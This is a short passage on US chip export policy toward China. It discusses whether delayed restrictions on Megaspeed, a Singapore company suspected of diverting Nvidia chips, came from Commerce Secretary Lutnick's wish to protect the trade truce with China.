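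There is some evidence that good relations can soften chip policy, as critics of the talks fear. Nvidia's customer Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China, had escaped earlier trade restrictions. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed them to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motives, however, and the Commerce Department says it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The delay also seems to have come from concern for the whole relationship, above all the trade truce, which now runs only until 10 January 2027.
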